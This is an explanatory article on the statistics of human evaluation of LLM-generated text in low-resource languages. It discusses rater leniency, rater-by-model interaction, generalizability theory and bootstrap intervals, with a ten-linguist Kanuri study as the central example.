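# How many human raters are needed to evaluate LLM-generated text in a low-resource language

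## Rating text when expert speakers are scarce, and the Kanuri experiment

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. To judge the writing, researchers often have people, called raters, read a sample of it and score each piece. For English text, a research team can hire about as many raters as it can pay for. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech data and usually few available expert evaluators, so the team often ends up with two or three raters. It then needs to know how far it can trust scores from so few people, and how many more raters it would need to trust them.

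Automatic scoring cannot yet replace raters who know the language. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate the fluency of generated text in six Southeast Asian languages from 1 to 5, then had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same texts. In Indonesian, the LLM's scores differed from the human ones by 0.12 points on average. In Hitu, an extremely low-resource language of Indonesia, they were 1.19 points higher than the human ones on average, and the LLM's ordering of the texts was almost unrelated to the human ordering (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order). *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, found that LLM judges and native speakers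 disagreed about which of two models wrote more correct language. The LLM judges rated a small GPT-2 model slightly above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, 2.66 to 2.56, while native speakers rated the Yandex model far higher, 3.82 to 2.33.

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had raters score "readability and naturalness", which covers how natural and culturally appropriate a sentence is in the target language, on a scale from 1 to 7. They illustrate the scale in English. "Many foods in our community can help our health" is ordinary English and gets a 7. "Many foods from community can help us health-wise" gets a 5 because a reader understands it at once but would never say it. "Our community many foods help health can" gets a 3 because the word order is wrong, and "Foods community our health help many can" gets a 1 because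 the reader has to work out what it means.

The illustration gives no examples for scores of 2, 4 and 6, which raters must judge for themselves, and two careful people can easily differ by a point on the same sentence. It also covers only one kind of bad output, since its four versions differ only in how well the English words are ordered. It doesn't include a good sentence in another language, the case that caused most of the trouble in Kanuri.

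### Reading a table of ratings

Here is a small invented example. Three raters score the same four sentences from one model on the 1 to 7 scale.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sentence's mean | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | **4** |

The **mean** is the sum of the scores divided by their number. Write *k* for the number of raters, *n* for the number of sentences rated per model, and $y_{ij}$ for the score that rater *j* gives sentence *i*. Then the model's mean is

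$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{ij}$$

which here is 48/12 = 4.

The **standard deviation** measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. For these twelve scores that gives $\sqrt{14/11} \approx 1.13$, so a typical score lies roughly a point from the mean.

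A **95% confidence interval** is a range around the observed mean, built by a method that would cover the true mean in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. The true mean is what the researchers would get from all the sentences the model could have written and all the raters they could have asked. The width of the interval depends on what counts as a repeat. If the same three people rated four new sentences of the same kind, the model's mean would probably move a little. Three new raters could move it a lot, since the mean in the table is 3.5 without rater A and 4.5 without rater B. An interval that allows only for new sentences can therefore be narrow and still miss the mean a different panel would have given.

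DeRenzi and colleagues report a score of 5.67 ± 0.94 for GPT-4o's Hausa sentences. The 0.94 is a standard deviation, which readers often mistake for a confidence interval because authors print both after a "±" sign. The team had only one linguist for Hausa, so the 0.94 describes how much that person's scores varied from sentence to sentence. Nobody can tell from it how a second linguist would have scored the sentences.

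The last term is **crossed design**, a study in which every rater scores every sentence from every model. Suppose that a second model is worse than the first and that each of the three raters scores it exactly one point lower on average, so A gives it a 4, B a 2 and C a 3. In a crossed design, any one rater's scores would put the models in the right order. But if A had read only the second model's sentences and B only the first's, the worse model would have won by 4 to 3, because A marks more generously than B. This tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do is called rater leniency, and it cancels out in a comparison between models only if the same people rate both. A crossed design therefore takes more work, since each of the few available experts has to read every sentence.

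### Three aims that need different numbers of raters

"How many raters are enough?" has no single answer, because people run rating studies for at least three purposes.

One purpose is to estimate a single model's mean, usually to decide whether its text is good enough for some use. DeRenzi and colleagues judged a model's sentences adequate for training speech recognition if their mean was above 5.0, and at least one model passed that threshold in eight of their ten languages. Raters' leniency carries over fully into this kind of estimate. The model in the invented table gets a 5 from rater A and a 3 from rater B, so whether it comes near the threshold depends on which rater the researchers found. Having A and B read another thousand sentences would measure each rater's opinion very precisely but wouldn't reduce the gap between them.

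Dialect can have the same effect. In the Javanese part of their study, Sinanta and colleagues gave models words from a dictionary of the Yogyakarta variety. An annotator who spoke the Arekan dialect found some of the resulting vocabulary unfamiliar, although the words were valid. On a panel of two, the mean score falls by half of whatever one rater deducts for dialect.

Other researchers need a score for each sentence. They may want to filter out bad sentences, train a classifier to do so (DeRenzi and colleagues tried this for the lowest-resource languages and saw no improvement), or check an automatic judge sentence by sentence. Each sentence gets exactly *k* scores however large *n* is, so adding sentences doesn't improve the score of any one of them. Differences in leniency hardly matter, though, as long as the same people rate every sentence. The three raters in the table disagree about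 the level, but all of them rate sentence 3 best and sentence 2 worst, so any one of them could do the sorting alone. Real raters agree less about the order. The rank correlation between the two annotators of Sinanta and colleagues was 0.77 in Acehnese and 0.33 in Javanese.

The third purpose is to rank models, as most published comparisons do. The number of raters needed then depends on how far apart the models are and whether raters agree about the gaps. Large gaps take few ratings to detect. In the Bashkir study, three native speakers read only 9 to 23 texts per model, but the models' mean scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82 on a five-point scale, and 13 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly in correctness of language.

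When models score close together, the choice of a few raters can change a study's conclusion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had three people per language rate translations of 50 sentences by three models. In Hausa, the human scores all lay between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. The raters preferred GPT-4o Mini, while every automatic metric ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first. The researchers concluded that automatic metrics follow human judgment only weakly in Hausa, with a rank correlation of 0.5, compared with a perfect 1.0 in Fongbe. They note that these values indicate only agreement in rank, and with three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1.0 to 0.5. If three other Hausa speakers had slightly preferred Claude, the study would have reached the opposite conclusion about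 the metrics.

DeRenzi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 674,000 Hausa sentences because it had the highest mean readability score, 5.67 against 5.14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both scores came from the one Hausa linguist. The choice may well have been right, since a gap of half a point from a single consistent reader is some evidence, but it depended on one person's taste.

### How many raters studies actually use

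*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent count, based on what 284 papers from leading language technology conferences disclosed about their human evaluations. Of these papers, 77% gave the number of annotators. The median among those was three, with 32% using exactly three and another 20% using two. The median number of texts rated was 170, with a range of 10 to 23,040. Only 9% of the 284 papers reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. None used a power analysis, which estimates before a study how many ratings are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

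Mei and colleagues took their papers from the 2024 ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL conferences and from ACL and NAACL in 2025. They kept only work on long-form generation, such as dialogue, summaries and stories, and excluded machine translation. They did not select for low-resource languages, so the figures describe habits across the field, including many studies that could have found a fourth or a tenth rater with more money. Scarcity of speakers therefore cannot be the main reason that the median is three. Three is the customary number, and Mei and colleagues found no consistent practice for justifying the size of a sample.

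Their count was also generous to authors. They gave credit for any information on a point, sufficient or not.

Studies in low-resource languages look much the same, with a few recent exceptions. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), on a Dravidian language of southern India, relied on three native speakers who had also helped document the grammar used in the prompts. They did not know which system had written which response, but they were not a random sample of Tulu speakers. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a large campaign that aimed for 15 raters per language pair. The organisers kept advertising but missed the target for some languages. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for two Oshiwambo dialects of southern Africa. Its designers chose a larger group of ordinary native speakers, drawn from a community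 of about 40 volunteers, over one or two raters with academic credentials.

| Study | Language | Raters | Texts or sentences rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinanta and colleagues | Six Southeast Asian languages | 2 per language | 810 per language |
| *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* | Bashkir | 3 | 100 |
| *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* | Tulu | 3 | 150 |
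| Adjovi and colleagues | Hausa and Fongbe | 3 per language | 50, each translated by 3 models |
| *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (planned) | Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama | About 5–10 per dialect | 50 |
| *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* | Indian languages | At least 5 per item (goal) | 3,000 source segments with 5 translations each (goal) |

Raters are rarely scarce because a language has too few speakers. They also need to read it comfortably, be reachable online, and have hours to spare for a dull task. Fongbe has 2.3 million speakers, but when Adjovi and colleagues asked their Fongbe evaluators to grade their own skills from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.57 for speaking, 3.00 for reading and 2.00 for writing. Few schools teach written Fongbe, so even a fluent native speaker can be unsure when judging written sentences.

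Tight budgets further reduce the number of raters. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a rating study prepared for 60 languages with unpaid volunteers. According to the paper, crowdsourcing sites have few native speakers for most of the 60, and the project lacked the money and time to hire several people for each language. Sinanta and colleagues instead reduced the number of models, dropping two open-weight ones after a preliminary check, partly to save their annotators' time for the stronger models.

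Researchers sometimes leave out raters they have already recruited. Adjovi and colleagues recruited seven evaluators for Fongbe and six for Hausa, but analysed ratings from only three per language to keep the comparison balanced. Using six per language would also have kept it balanced. Some of the thirteen may not have been proficient enough (one Hausa evaluator had only intermediate command of the language) or may not have finished. But if the extra ratings were usable, excluding them discarded the information that is hardest to get.

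### Ten linguists and 400 sentences

DeRenzi and colleagues wanted cheap training data for speech recognition in African languages. They planned to have LLMs write sentences, have text-to-speech software read them aloud, and train a recogniser on the result. This only works if the sentences are decent, so they first compared models in ten languages: Hausa, Northern Somali, Yoruba, Wolof, Dholuo, Kanuri, Chichewa, Twi, Kinande and Bambara. Each model had to write simple sentences and questions of 5 to 15 words directly in the target language, on 34 themes, with an English translation. Linguists from Translators without Borders, a volunteer network of the nonprofit CLEAR Global, then scored about 1,200 shuffled sentences per language.

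Two or three linguists per language rated most of this text. The researchers found that the identity of the linguist had a significant effect on the ratings, and that in four languages, including Kanuri, it accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. Because differences between linguists could distort a comparison of models, the researchers ran a supplementary study to find out how many linguists a reliable evaluation needs.

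They chose Kanuri for it, a Saharan language of West and Central Africa with an estimated 9.6 million first-language speakers and very little digital text. Kanuri and Kinande were the only two languages in which no model had reached a mean of 4.0. Ten linguists, all native speakers, independently scored the same 400 sentences. Two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had each written 100 of them. The sentences were shuffled, and the linguists did not know which model had written each one. Besides scoring readability and naturalness, they marked whether each sentence was grammatical and whether all its words belonged to the target language. This crossed design, with *k* = 10 and *n* = 100, yields 4,000 readability scores, 1,000 for each model. That is an unusually large amount of expert attention for a language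 like Kanuri, and it lets researchers check what they would have concluded with only two, three or five of the ten linguists.

Apart from the usual differences in leniency, the linguists broadly agreed on how the models ranked, except for GPT-4o. Three linguists rated it the best of the four models, and two of them gave it means of 6.6 or higher, close to perfect. The other seven, rating the same hundred sentences, ranked it the worst, with means of 1.4 or lower, close to the bottom of the scale.

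Leniency does not explain this, because a lenient rater would have scored all four models higher. These three raters favoured GPT-4o in particular, which is an extreme case of rater-by-model interaction, a rater's tendency to favour or penalise one model more than other raters do. Averaging does not help much. GPT-4o's mean over resampled panels of two linguists was 2.61, but at least nine of the ten linguists had given it a mean more than a point away from that.

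Suppose the researchers had followed common practice and used three linguists, drawn at random from these ten. Of the 120 possible panels, 35 (29%) would include none of the three enthusiasts and would agree unanimously that GPT-4o is the worst model. Another 63 would have one enthusiast and two dissenters. In the remaining 22 (18%), enthusiasts would be the majority, so most of the panel would think GPT-4o is the best of the four models at writing Kanuri.

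Something like the unanimous panel seems to have occurred in an earlier round of the same project. Reviewers scored 200 standard GPT-4o sentences that were supposed to be Kanuri, giving them a mean of 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.70. With a mean that low and so little spread, no reviewer could have scored most of the sentences near 7. Anyone looking at those figures would have concluded that the model was bad and the raters agreed, with no reason to suspect that three in ten linguists might say the opposite.

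DeRenzi and colleagues then interviewed the lead Kanuri reviewer, who explained that the GPT-4o text was high-quality Hausa, not Kanuri. GPT-4.5's sentences were mostly Kanuri, but they often switched into Hausa and may have included words from neither language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were mostly Kanuri with the occasional unknown word. According to the lead reviewer, the instructions required a low score for text in another language, so the seven linguists who gave low scores were right and the three who gave high scores were wrong.

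This is one person's account of a sample of the text, and the published explanation does not include the three enthusiasts' side, but it fits the other evidence well. Hausa is a much larger language of the same region, with around 50 million first-language speakers, so a Kanuri linguist may well read it fluently. It belongs to a different language family, Chadic, so the dispute is unlikely to have been over a borderline dialect. GPT-4o was also good at Hausa, judging by its mean score of 5.67 from the Hausa linguist. A reader who took the question to be "is this a natural sentence?" could honestly answer 7, while one who took it to be "is this a natural *Kanuri* sentence?" had to answer 1. If that is what happened, the two groups were measuring different things, and a larger panel with the same mix of interpretations would only produce a more precise average somewhere between the two. After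 the whole project ended in March 2026, CLEAR Global concluded that human evaluation in low-resource languages needs stricter protocols as well as more reviewers.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so their Kanuri scores are no longer a good basis for choosing a model. The measurement problem remains, though. In October 2026, Sinanta and colleagues reported tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When they simply asked these models to write in Hitu, on average 84% of the words in the output were missing from their Hitu dictionary. That dictionary has only 1,347 entries, so some of the missing words must be genuine Hitu. But native speakers also gave this text low average fluency scores, between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 5. The three models come from the cheaper tier of each company's range, and larger ones may do better.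 Two native speakers rated the Hitu text, and each of the other five languages also had two.

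## Where differences between ratings come from

In the main evaluation by DeRenzi and colleagues, GPT-4.5's Kanuri sentences had a mean readability score of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.10. The largest possible standard deviation with that mean is about 2.25, so at least 85% of the scores must have been 1s or 7s. GPT-4.5 may have written a few excellent sentences among many bad ones, or one linguist may have liked sentences that another rejected. Rating more sentences would make the mean more precise in the first case but would help little in the second. The mean and standard deviation aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so researchers split each rating into parts.

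### The parts of a rating

Let $y_{mij}$ be the score that rater *j* gives to sentence *i* by model *m*. A simple statistical model of it is

$$y_{mij} = \mu + a_m + s_{mi} + r_j + c_{mj} + e_{mij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean across models, sentences and raters, and the other terms are departures from it.

The model effect $a_m$ is the difference researchers usually want to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Kanuri sentences averaged 2.67 in the main evaluation and OpenAI o1's averaged 1.51. Part of that gap is presumably a real difference between the models. The sentence effect $s_{mi}$ is how much better or worse one sentence is than the model's usual output. For example, most readers would probably mark down a Claude 3.5 Sonnet sentence with an unknown word in it.

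A Kanuri linguist who scores every model half a point higher than the average linguist does has a leniency $r_j$ of +0.5. The rater-by-model interaction $c_{mj}$ is what remains of a rater's opinion of a model after allowing for leniency. It was very large for the three linguists who gave GPT-4o high marks for writing Hausa.

The residual $e_{mij}$ is everything else that affected a single score. The linguist may have misread the sentence or known a word that the others did not. If each rater scores each sentence only once, nobody can distinguish a one-time mistake from a lasting disagreement about that sentence.

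Suppose that $\mu$ is 2.5. A fairly good model (+0.5) produces a sentence that is better than its usual output (+1), and the sentence goes to a strict rater (−0.5) who slightly favors this model (+0.2). These terms add up to 3.7, and a residual of +0.3 brings the recorded rating to 4.

### The error in one model's mean

Each source of error has a variance component *V*, which is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its effects. For example, $V_{\text{leniency}}$ is the variance of $r_j$ across all the raters the researchers could have recruited. If the effects are independent, the average of *N* effects, each with variance *V*, has variance *V*/*N*, and this rule is enough to calculate the error in a model's mean.

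In a crossed design, a model's mean is an average of *nk* scores. Those scores contain only *k* different leniency effects, because each rater brings the same leniency to all *n* sentences. Leniency therefore contributes $V_{\text{leniency}}/k$ to the variance of the mean. The interaction also contributes its variance divided by *k*, since each rater has one attitude to this model. There are *n* different sentence effects, and only the residual is new in every score. Adding these up gives

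$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{V_{\text{leniency}} + V_{\text{interaction}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{sentence}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{residual}}}{nk}$$

The variance from leniency and interaction does not depend on *n*, so having the raters read more sentences cannot bring the total variance below $(V_{\text{leniency}} + V_{\text{interaction}})/k$.

This example uses invented variances of 0.5 for leniency, 0.3 for interaction, 1.0 for sentences and 1.0 for the residual. The standard error is the square root of the total and measures how far the observed mean typically lies from the true mean.

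| Raters | Sentences | Leniency and interaction | Sentences' part | Residual part | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.267 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.280 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.268 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.30 |

With three raters, going from 100 to 1,000 sentences takes 2,700 extra scores per model and lowers the standard error by 0.01. Keeping 100 sentences and adding seven raters takes 700 extra scores and nearly halves the standard error. A team that treated its 300 scores from three raters as independent observations would calculate a standard error of about 0.1, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

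Real raters can differ far more than the example assumes. For GPT-4o in Kanuri, the linguists' reported means imply a variance of at least 4 for leniency and interaction together, compared with 0.8 in the example. With three raters, the standard error would be more than one point. This case also shows that the formula simplifies by using the same $V_{\text{interaction}}$ for every model, since raters may agree well about three models and disagree sharply about a fourth.

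### The error in a comparison

Now suppose that the same *k* people rate two models, each of which has written its own *n* sentences. Subtracting one model's mean from the other's removes $\mu$ and also every $r_j$, because each rater's leniency is in both means. What remains is the true difference between the models plus two separate sets of interaction, sentence and residual effects. The variances of independent errors add up, so

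$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\left(\frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{sentence}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{residual}}}{nk}\right)$$

With the same invented variances and 100 sentences per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.48 with three raters and 0.29 with ten. If a different panel of three had rated each model, differences in leniency between raters would not have cancelled out, and the standard error would have been 0.75.

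The formula is too pessimistic in some studies. If every model translates the same source sentences, the difficulty of those sentences largely cancels too. If two models write similarly, a rater who dislikes one probably dislikes the other, so part of the interaction cancels as well.

The interaction still limits how much extra sentences can help. With three raters, even unlimited sentences would only reduce the standard error in the example from 0.48 to 0.45. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found the same limit with LLM judges. On three of four sets of test prompts, two judges scoring answers to 30 prompts compared models more reliably than one judge could with any number of prompts. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 prompts to match two judges with 30. The analysis used nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, which made the limit stricter than it would be for a sensible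 panel.

Anand also found that the interaction almost vanished when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Human raters might also benefit from this method, but it would not have resolved the dispute in Kanuri, because a linguist who accepts good Hausa as a good answer would still prefer it to mediocre Kanuri.

Correcting for raters' leniency afterwards is hard when different people rate different material. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in fortnightly batches, and not every reviewer scored every batch. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in one set of scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Reviewers differed in severity on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether the video froze, so subtracting a single leniency figure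 for each person would not have worked.

### Linguists and models in the African languages

DeRenzi and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the squared variation in the scores into a "sum of squares" for each factor, here the model and the linguist. In Chichewa, Kanuri, Northern Somali and Wolof, the linguist's sum of squares was larger, meaning that linguists accounted for more of the variation than models did.

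The rankings of models in those four languages may still be reliable. The invented raters A, B and C gave one model means of 5, 3 and 4 and a worse model means of 4, 2 and 3. With four sentences per model, the sum of squares is 16 for raters and 6 for models, but all three raters prefer the same model. If A had instead given the two models 5 and 3, B had given them 3 and 5, and C had given both a 4, all three raters would have the same overall mean, so the sum of squares for raters would be zero. But the ranking would depend entirely on which raters the researchers asked.

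Real raters can also differ greatly in how high they score while agreeing on the order of the items. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), the reliability of human ratings of dialogues appeared close to zero on most questions when the analysis counted leniency as noise. Separating out leniency showed that the raters agreed on the relative order of the dialogues. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve LLMs that graded essays differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Their correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so severity had little to do with how well an LLM ordered the essays.

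The mean scores in the four African languages suggest that the result has more than one explanation. In Northern Somali, the three models scored 6.06, 6.03 and 5.97. A ranking of them is unreliable because they were practically tied, and even mild differences in leniency would outweigh such small gaps. In Wolof, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.77, while GPT-4o and o1 both scored 5.04. That lead of 0.73 may well persist with other linguists, however much they differ in leniency.

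Whether the result would hold with other raters depends on the rater-by-model interaction, and the paper reports no interaction term for any language. It does report that the choice of model had a significant effect on the ratings (p < 0.05), but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an analysis has no interaction term, raters' disagreements about particular models end up in the residual. The test then treats them as noise that averages out over hundreds of sentences, when they average out only as more raters are added.

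Differences in leniency could have distorted the rankings if the designs were not fully crossed. In most of the experiments, the linguists first compared three or four models on 600 sentences and then rated another 600 from the best model alone. If different linguists rated the second set, or the same linguists rated different shares of it, their leniency would have changed only that model's mean.

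### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating all these components, including the missing interaction. Most researchers date it to a 1972 monograph by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, who had done the work mainly in the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*). The founding paper, *Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963), redefines reliability as how well one can generalise from an observation to a "universe" of observations. In a rating study, the universe would be the scores that all suitable raters would give to all the sentences a model could write.

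*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to several sources of error at once. It distinguished a generalizability study, which estimates the variance components, from a decision study, which collects the scores that someone will act on. Researchers can use the estimates from the generalizability study to design the decision study. The ten-linguist Kanuri experiment could serve as a generalizability study for smaller evaluations of similar text.

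In a worked example from Gleser and colleagues, two psychiatrists rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. The patients correspond to the models in an LLM evaluation. The estimated variance of the psychiatrists' leniency was −0.014. A true variance cannot be negative, and Gleser and colleagues explain that such an estimate suggests the true value is zero or small. The interaction between psychiatrist and patient had a variance of 0.192, compared with 0.419 for real differences between patients. So the psychiatrists were about equally strict but disagreed somewhat about which patients were more anxious.

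In the terms of *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), judging whether a model's mean exceeds 5.0 is an absolute decision and ranking models is a relative one. Leniency counts as error only in absolute decisions.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied the theory to a low-resource setting. Eight LLMs summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The researchers published the mean squares, which are sums of squares divided by the number of independent comparisons behind them. The mean square was 20.25 for the rater-by-model interaction and 0.64 for the residual. In this design, the interaction's mean square should equal the residual variance plus 290 times the interaction variance, so

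$$V_{\text{interaction}} \approx \frac{20.25 - 0.64}{290} \approx 0.07$$

The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and a similar calculation gives leniency a variance of about 0.57, roughly eight times that of the interaction. Leniency cancels out when the models are compared, but the interaction doesn't. With three raters, the interaction alone gives the difference between any two models a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.07/3} \approx 0.21$, and the best and worst of the eight models were only 0.34 points apart.

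The differences between models were highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶) in the conventional test, which compares them with the residual. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared them with the interaction instead, the p-value was 0.76. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, but first when one rater was left out and last when another was. A published ranking with a tiny p-value can therefore depend on which three people did the rating. Rating emojis is an unusually vague task, though, and raters probably agree more about whether a sentence is natural.

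For a design like the Kanuri one, the lme4 package for R can estimate the components from a single line, `score ~ model + (1|sentence) + (1|rater) + (1|rater:model)`, provided that every sentence has its own label. The method also works when a few scores are missing. When Kishore (2026) deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, no component changed by more than 0.001.

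Estimates of variance components are least reliable when there are few raters. Shavelson and Webb call this estimation the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, because the results are unstable at ordinary sample sizes. In Kishore's tutorial, three LLMs acted as raters and produced 7,200 scores, but the estimated variance of their leniency, 0.077, still had a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

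The variance of the rater-by-model interaction is somewhat easier to estimate, because each rater has a separate interaction effect for every model. With three raters and four models, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 4.9 times the estimate, assuming normally distributed effects and a negligible residual. With ten raters, it would run from 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate. A team with three raters therefore can't learn much from its own scores about how much three other raters would have disagreed with them. It would do better to use variance estimates from a larger study of a similar task, if one exists.

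## What a bootstrap interval shows as raters are added

Without estimating variance components, a team with ten raters can find out how much a smaller panel's result depends on who is in it. The team can simulate the smaller study thousands of times, using a few of the ten raters each time, and see how much the results vary. This method is called the bootstrap, and DeRenzi and colleagues used it on their Kanuri scores.

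### Resampling with replacement

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains the method with a student's record of television advertising. In ten half-hours of basic cable channels, the student found a mean of 9.21 minutes of commercials. To learn how far off that mean might be, the student would ideally record many more sets of ten half-hours. The bootstrap uses the ten recorded values as a stand-in for all half-hours of television and draws new sets from them:

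1. Draw ten values at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Some values will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the ten drawn values.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining means run from 8.38 to 9.99, which is the 95% bootstrap interval. If the values weren't put back after each draw, every set would contain the same ten values and have the same mean.

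For a simple mean like this one, the usual formula for the standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, does nearly as well as the bootstrap. The formula gives 0.441, and the standard deviation of the resampled means was 0.416. The bootstrap figure is lower because the method slightly understates the spread in small samples. If the student draws more sets, the result will be smoother, but it will contain no new information about television. The means will still centre on 9.21, even if the true average is 8.

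### The Kanuri procedure

DeRenzi and colleagues made two changes to this recipe. They drew whole linguists, each with all of that person's scores, and they varied the number drawn. For one model and a panel of *k* linguists, the steps are:

1. Draw *k* linguists from the ten, with replacement.
2. Pick a random 50 sentences.
3. Average the scores that these linguists gave these sentences.
4. Repeat many times and read off the middle 95% of the averages.

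The intervals narrowed for all four models as the number of linguists grew. The researchers give widths for the least and most consistent cases they discuss:

| Model | Width with 2 linguists | Width with 4 linguists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 3.91 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.60 | 2.13 | 0.82 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, an interval 5.86 points wide must start at 1.14 or lower and end at 6.86 or higher, so a study with two linguists could have given GPT-4o almost any score.

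The Claude ratings, which the researchers describe as relatively stable, are more stable than GPT-4o's, but 2.13 points is still a lot. In the researchers' English illustration of the scale, two points separate a sentence with the wrong word order from one that a reader understands at once. Four linguists might still tell Claude from another model, because differences in the linguists' leniency cancel out in that comparison.

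The two linguists who liked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Kanuri most scored it about 2.6 points higher on average than the two who liked it least, ignoring the variation from the choice of sentences. We can work this out from the width of the two-linguist interval. When two linguists are drawn from ten with replacement, the lowest possible result comes from drawing the strictest linguist twice, which happens 1% of the time. The next lowest comes from drawing the two strictest together, which happens 2% of the time. These add up to 3%, just past the 2.5% cutoff, so the interval starts at the average of the two strictest linguists. By the same reasoning, it ends at the average of the two most generous.

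### The square-root rule

If raters are independent draws from one population, there is a simple rule for how fast the interval should narrow. The variance of their average is proportional to 1/*k*, as Pieper and Voran show in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) for ratings of audio and video. The width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so

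$$\text{width} \approx 2 \times 1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the linguists' means and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that cover 95% of a normal distribution. Doubling the number of raters should multiply the width by $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and halving the width takes four times as many raters.

The rule that interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes works well when there are many votes. In *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020) studied ratings of speech quality on a scale from 1 to 5. In three laboratory experiments with 192, 96 and 128 votes per condition, the average interval widths were 0.20, 0.31 and 0.26. Multiplying each width by the square root of its number of votes gives nearly constant values of 2.8, 3.0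 and 2.9. In their online experiments, the width fell below 0.4 after about 60 votes and below 0.3 after about 115. Scaling from the 60-vote result by the rule gives 107 votes for a width of 0.3, close to the observed 115.

With two to four linguists, the fit is worse. Claude's ratio of 0.82 means its interval narrowed more slowly than the rule predicts. Part of the reason is that adding linguists doesn't reduce the error from the choice of sentences, but this effect is probably small. In the main evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Kanuri scores had a standard deviation of 1.64. Even if all that variation came from the sentences, and the ten linguists' scores varied as much, the ratio would rise only from 0.71 to 0.75.

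The rest may come from the small pool. Suppose nine of ten linguists gave a model the same mean score and the tenth scored it far higher. In a draw of two, the outlier is picked twice only 1% of the time, so the upper end of the interval is the mean score when the outlier fills one of the two places. In a draw of four, the outlier fills at least two places 5% of the time and more than two only 0.4% of the time, so the upper end is the same. Doubling the panel would not narrow the interval. A milder version of this pattern could explain Claude's ratio, but two published widths aren't enough to confirm it.

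### Reconstructing GPT-4o's interval

The published facts nearly determine the linguists' mean ratings of GPT-4o. Seven of the ten linguists gave it a mean of 1.4 or lower, and two gave it 6.6 or higher. Resampling doesn't shift the centre, so the ten means should average about 2.61. The remaining linguist's mean must then lie between 2.3 and 5.9.

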